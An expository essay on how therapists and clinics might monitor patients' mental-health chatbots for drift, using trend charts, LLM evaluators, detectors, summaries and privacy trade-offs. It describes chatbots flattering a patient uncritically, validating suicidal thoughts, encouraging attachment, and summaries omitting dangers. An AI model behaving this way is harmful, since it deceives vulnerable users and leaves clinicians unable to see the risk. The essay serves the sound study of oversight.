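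Real scores would also vary by chance. If their standard deviation were 0.05, this chart would give a false alarm about once every 74 weeks for a patient whose chatbot hadn't changed, according to a standard approximation. A therapist with 30 such patients would get one every two or three weeks. Raising the alarm level to 0.25 would reduce the therapist's false alarms to about one every 14 weeks, and would delay the signal in the example only until week 7. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the original chart would give a false alarm about every ten weeks for each patient, which is probably too often for it to be of much use.

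The example also overstates the chart's advantage, because a limit of 0.70 is so high that it almost never gives a false alarm. A fixed limit of 0.64 would give false alarms about as rarely as the chart with its alarm level at 0.25 and catch this steady rise at about the same time. The chart's advantage is much larger when a change is small but lasting. If the score rose to 0.55 and stayed there, the chart would signal after about 9 weeks on average and the fixed limit after about 29.

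### What death records revealed

Similar charts have exposed harm that nobody noticed in individual cases. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes one victim, an 81-year-old woman with a bad chest whose family found her dead at home in January 1986, after Shipman had arranged to visit. A death like that raises little suspicion on its own, and 16 years passed before anyone concluded that he had killed her.

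Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a close relative of the CUSUM to past records. The method compares the running count of deaths with the number expected among similar patients. For Shipman's patients aged 65 and over, it could have raised an alarm in 1985, 13 years before his arrest. With a different data source and comparison group, it would not have raised one until 1997. For babies who had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995, the alarm could have come after the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published. The results of a team of heart surgeons in London did not deviate significantly from what was expected.

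The researchers chose Shipman and Bristol because they already knew something had gone wrong there, so the analysis doesn't show how many innocent doctors would also have set off an alarm. Spiegelhalter and Best report a feasibility study that does. Of 1,009 family doctors, 12 set off an alarm between 1993 and 1999. One was Shipman, and the other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. Because only one of the 12 alarms pointed to a crime, Spiegelhalter and Best recommend the charts as a screening tool for deciding where to investigate.

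Uncritical agreement is harder to chart than deaths because someone must first define it. The 12-year difference between the two possible alarms for Shipman shows that the choice of comparison also matters a great deal. Lena's therapist could compare the chatbot's recent replies with those from her first weeks, but would then miss a fault present from the start. Comparing them with its replies to other patients might flag Lena only because she has more quarrels.

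### How little one patient's record can show

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested CUSUM charts on language models tracking quantities such as budgets and stock over 100-turn conversations. Every question had an exact answer, and in 18 conversations per model the difficulty changed partway through. Of those 18 changes, the chart caught 6 within 33 turns in one of the two models used to validate the method, and 1 in the other. A revised chart, designed after seeing these results, caught 14 of the 18 in one of those models but also signalled a change in 3 of 12 conversations where the difficulty stayed the same.

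One reason is that a single conversation contains too little information. Şenol derives the smallest change that a simple limit on average accuracy can reliably detect:

δ = (z₁₋α × σ₀ + z_β × σ₁) / √(m × W)

W is the number of recent replies in the average, m is the number of conversations pooled, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single result before and after the change. The two z values depend on how many false alarms and missed changes the user will accept. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of answers right, and the user wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop with a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 20 replies in the average, the smallest detectable drop is about 24 percentage points for one conversation and about 5 for 18 pooled conversations. Checking after every reply creates more chances for a false alarm, which raises these minimums to 38 and 9 points.

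The same formula gives a rough estimate of what Lena's therapist could detect. If the chatbot initially takes Lena's side uncritically in half of her conversations, and the therapist averages the latest 20 (four weeks' worth), that share would have to rise to about 76% for a single check to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Scoring each conversation on a scale would provide more information than a yes or no, but not enough to make a slight drift obvious in a month.

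Pooling many patients' conversations would tend to hide a drift that affected only Lena, a limit it shares with Grow Therapy's central review.

Şenol also found that as GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, its repeated answers to the same question became more alike. Similarly, a therapist would learn little about whether a chatbot's advice was still sound from seeing that its tone had stayed consistent and coherent over several weeks.

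### Can software supply the score?

Only software could score every conversation every week. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) tested how closely a language model's ratings match experts' ratings. They generated 116 ten-turn dialogues between simulated patients and AI therapists. Two licensed practitioners of cognitive behavioural therapy rated 11 skills in these dialogues and marked four kinds of safety failure, such as recommending a drug or not addressing a crisis. Together they supplied 993 ratings.

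The model's skill ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with the experts', where 1 means both put the dialogues in the same order. The model caught 90% of safety failures on average, but its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was only 0.55. Together these averages suggest that about four in ten of its safety flags were correct.

The experts also disagreed with each other, most of all on guided discovery, the skill of asking questions that help patients examine their own thinking. Their agreement on it was 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.72 for pacing. Lena's chatbot does nearly the opposite of guided discovery when it endorses her view of her sister. Huang and colleagues left guided discovery out when they used the model's ratings to train a chatbot, because they kept only skills on which the experts agreed at least moderately.

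### Where clinicians agree

Other attempts to rate chatbots have run into the same problem. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes three psychiatrists who rated 360 AI-written replies using a shared rubric. Their agreement on eight qualities ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually accept as a minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some were consistently stricter than others, so averaging ratings from more psychiatrists would make the score steadier but wouldn't settle who was right.

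In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), three clinicians rated each chatbot conversation about adolescent mental health. Their agreement was 0.55, even after two sessions to align their standards. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time if half the replies were undesirable.

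Clinicians agree more often on some questions. Two psychologists judged whether conversations with the chatbot Ash contained signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and they agreed on 332 of 343, according to Stamatis and colleagues. They were judging what patients wrote, which is closer to a matter of fact than whether a chatbot answered well. But clinicians can also reach reasonable agreement on replies, although an early result was poor. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early trial of a test for how chatbots handle suicide risk, in which clinicians gave matching ratings only 36% to 48% of the time. In a later validation, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77.

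A clinic that wants to track sycophancy would therefore do better to ask its evaluator narrow questions. Two readers may disagree on "Was this reply sycophantic?", but they could usually agree on "Did the chatbot suggest any explanation for the sister's behaviour other than Lena's?"

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft have built a detector of this kind, described in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026). It looks for eight risky behaviours that a reader can recognise in one reply, such as claiming emotions, encouraging attachment or promising to agree unconditionally. A lightweight classifier screens every reply, and a language model checks only the suspicious ones. On replies that a person had labelled, 86% of the detector's flags were correct and it found 76% of the cases, averaged across the eight behaviours.

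They then ran it on 6,237 chatbot replies from the logs of people who had developed delusions. After a reply that showed one of these behaviours, the next reply was about four to seven times as likely as usual to show it too. A monitor could count such clusters from week to week, but Akpinar and colleagues measured them only within conversations and left the question of which patterns predict harm to later research. Their list also omits ordinary sycophancy, so a chatbot that took Lena's side every night would not be flagged unless it promised to keep doing so.

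An evaluator that is too lenient can still be useful for a trend chart if it is equally lenient every week, because subtracting the baseline removes the error. But the early VERA-MH evaluator gave its top rating 88% of the time, compared with 46% for clinicians, and never gave its worst. When nearly every score is at the top, the chart can miss changes in the chatbot. Updating the evaluator could also shift the scores in a way that looks like a change in the chatbot, so the clinic would have to keep the old version or rescore earlier conversations with the new one.

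None of these projects tested its evaluator on weeks of one patient's conversations. For such a test, clinicians would have to read the histories themselves and agree about them. The median log in Moore and colleagues' collection would take 34 hours to read, so three clinicians reading 20 logs of that length would need about 2,000 hours. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking the patient instead, using software that estimates traits such as loneliness from what people write. They warn that such estimates are only weak approximations without proper validation. The symptom questionnaires that many therapists already use are much better tested.

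### What developers do across conversations

The companies that run general-purpose chatbots can analyse histories that a therapist never sees. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that a specially trained model writes and ChatGPT can use in later conversations. A question about medicine doses might look harmless on its own but get a more careful answer if the user had written about suicide two days earlier. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

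In OpenAI's own tests of risk spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses rose by 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the 39% improvement could be a rise from 50% to 70% or from 70% to 97%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes.

These notes could help ChatGPT respond better if Lena hinted at suicide on several nights. They cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would leave out the quarrel with her sister. Her therapist would not receive them.

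In May 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, an optional feature that connects users who are thinking about suicide with someone they trust. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that a person already in crisis may find it hard to set up. A therapist could help a patient set it up during an appointment.

Developers may also be able to detect harmful replies that contain no openly dangerous words. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) describes GAUGE, a detector for replies that steer a user towards a worse emotional state, for instance by validating suicidal thoughts through romantic metaphors. It outperformed ordinary safety filters on tests of harmful dialogue. But GAUGE uses the model's internal calculations while the model is writing, so a therapist who has only the transcript can't use it.

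### Summaries that leave out the danger

A therapist with ten conversations to read before an appointment may ask an AI model to summarise them. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) suggests that the summary could omit a danger if the instruction is too narrow. Shin created 64 short radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and a separate, dangerous finding, such as air trapped in the chest and pressing on the lungs. When told to report everything significant, four models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. When told to report only the nodule, none of the four models mentioned it in any case.

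The models had arguably done what the instruction asked, but such a summary can still fail a therapist. If she asks for a summary of what Lena said about her sister, it could be accurate and well written but leave out that Lena wrote, on the same night, that she would rather not wake up. The therapist would have no reason to suspect an omission unless she read the conversation, which the summary was meant to spare her. Even then she might miss the omission, as clinicians often did in Bedi and colleagues' study.

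The effect ranged from minimal to complete across the seven models that Shin tested, and one company's leading model kept reporting dangers even under a narrow instruction. When Shin asked a separate model an open-ended question about what was missing, it restored every omitted finding in 24 cases. A clinic could run the same check on each summary. But Shin's cases were short and stated the danger outright. A chat log can run to thousands of messages, and no single message states that the chatbot has been turning Lena against her sister.

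Quoting the transcript is another safeguard. *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents software that screens therapy sessions and sends urgent cases to a supervisor with the exact lines that caused concern, so that the supervisor can disagree before acting. Exact quotes protect against a misleading paraphrase, but they don't reveal lines that the software overlooks. In a test on 22 sessions, the software identified risk correctly in 14.

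### Simpler checks

Clinics could also use several checks that need little or no new technology.

| Check | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing early and late transcripts | A chatbot that has become more one-sided | Sycophancy that was there from the start |
| Reading a random sample | Common faults, including those that software doesn't flag | A rare danger to one patient |
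| Planting test cases | How many problems reviewers overlook | Weaknesses that the planted cases don't test |
| Notices of model changes | That earlier reviews may be out of date | Drift between updates |
| Tracking hours of use | Growing dependence or lost sleep | Harm in short daytime conversations |

Comparing early and late transcripts has some indirect support. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes 229 real conversations in which a harmful behaviour appeared only after the first exchange. The researchers selected them for this pattern, so they don't show how common it is. In the simulated conversations of *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), worrying behaviour generally increased as the conversation went on. But in some it rose and then fell, so a therapist who compared only the beginning with the end could miss the worst part. Adding one transcript from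 the middle would take little extra time and reduce that risk.

Random samples are inefficient when problems are rare, as the Ash audit showed, but without them a clinic learns nothing about conversations its software has passed as safe.

Planted cases measure a reviewer's sensitivity, which ordinary supervision can't. A clinic could add invented conversations to a reviewer's queue, much as Evans and colleagues added old mammograms to radiologists' normal work. It would need quite a lot of them to get a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted problems, her estimated sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If she catches 60 of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 70%. Testing whether she notices gradual sycophancy would require a whole invented history for each case, which takes much longer to write and read.

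The cases should also include problems that reviewers aren't expecting. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla in the scan. A therapist checking only for suicidal messages could similarly overlook a growing delusion. If the clinic also runs its software on the planted cases, it can do a small version of the paired-error audit to see whether the software and the reviewers miss the same problems.

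If therapists were notified of model changes, they would know when to check a patient's chatbot again after a shift like the one Kirgis and colleagues found in GPT-5. OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations and scored it at 92% compliance with the company's desired behaviour, compared with 27% for the version released less than three months earlier.

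A trend chart also needs attention after an update. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers be ready to recalibrate when a system's behaviour changes. But a clinic that starts a new baseline after each update will accept any new fault as normal, so it should first compare conversations from just before and just after the change.

Hours of use are easy to chart, and clinicians can count them without first agreeing on what they mean. A steady rise in messages after midnight would have been a useful warning in several published cases in which sleeplessness came before psychosis. It could also mean that a patient has a new baby or works night shifts. Lena already talks to her chatbot most nights, so only a change from her own pattern would be informative, and the quarrel could get worse without any such change.

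The way patients write might help identify those at risk, but an older study shows the difficulty. *Building a Natural Language Processing Artificial Intelligence to Predict Suicide-Related Events* (Bhandarkar, Arya and colleagues, 2023) analysed portal messages that patients had sent in the 30 days before a suicide attempt, a suicide, or a hospital visit for depression or suicidal thoughts. Only 15 of the 420 messages contained a word like "suicide" or "suicidal", so a keyword search would have missed nearly all of them. The best model, which relied heavily on tone, had a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 69%. In a clinic where 5 of 1,000 patients are in danger, that would mean about 3 correct alerts and 308 false ones. Modern language models interpret text far better than this model, which mostly counted words, but they face the same low base rate.

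### What monitoring costs the patient

All of these methods require collecting information about Lena, and the more revealing ones generally require more. A count of her messages after midnight discloses little, while a full transcript includes her private thoughts and the behaviour of her sister, who hasn't agreed to have this information collected.

Akpinar and colleagues suggest scoring only the chatbot's replies, restricting access to the results and deleting them when they are no longer needed. Scoring only the replies gives limited privacy, because a chatbot often repeats what the user has told it. They also warn against using their detector to make judgments about particular users, which is what a therapist would want it for. A clinic could respect that warning by treating a flag only as a reason to ask Lena a question, not as a finding about her.

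Lena's consent means little unless she knows who can read her conversations, how often they read them and what would trigger a call. A patient who agrees to "quality monitoring" may not realise that her own therapist can see what she types at night, and she may write something different if she knows.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide after confiding her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A therapist who could have read those messages might have been able to help, but Rottenberg might never have written them if she had known her therapist would see them. We can't tell from her case which is more likely, and it probably differs from patient to patient.

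Access could also make therapists responsible for more than they can do. A therapist who can open ten conversations but reads two may later have to explain why she didn't open the one that mattered. If a chart shows a warning on Friday evening, it may be unclear who should have seen it before Monday. She could agree with Lena in writing on what she reads and when, and state that nobody is watching at night. That might not protect her in court, but it would stop Lena from relying on monitoring that isn't happening.

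A patient who dislikes the arrangement can also open another chatbot in seconds. Akpinar and colleagues note that heavy-handed safety measures can push users towards less restrictive platforms, and Varadarajan's survey suggests that people at higher risk have less enthusiasm for a handoff to a human. Suppose a detector catches 90% of patients in danger who use the supervised chatbot, but 40% of patients in danger have moved elsewhere. It then catches

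0.90 × 0.60 = 54%

of all those in danger. The clinic's own figures would still show 90%, and there would be fewer alerts than before, which could look like an improvement.

A therapist might therefore find more harm with a less intrusive arrangement than with a stricter one. The therapist could receive alerts only about immediate danger, see how often Lena used the chatbot without seeing the text, and ask her to choose an early and a late conversation about her sister for them to read together. If Lena's use of the supervised chatbot suddenly dropped, the log couldn't show whether she was feeling better or had started talking to a different one, so her therapist would have to ask.
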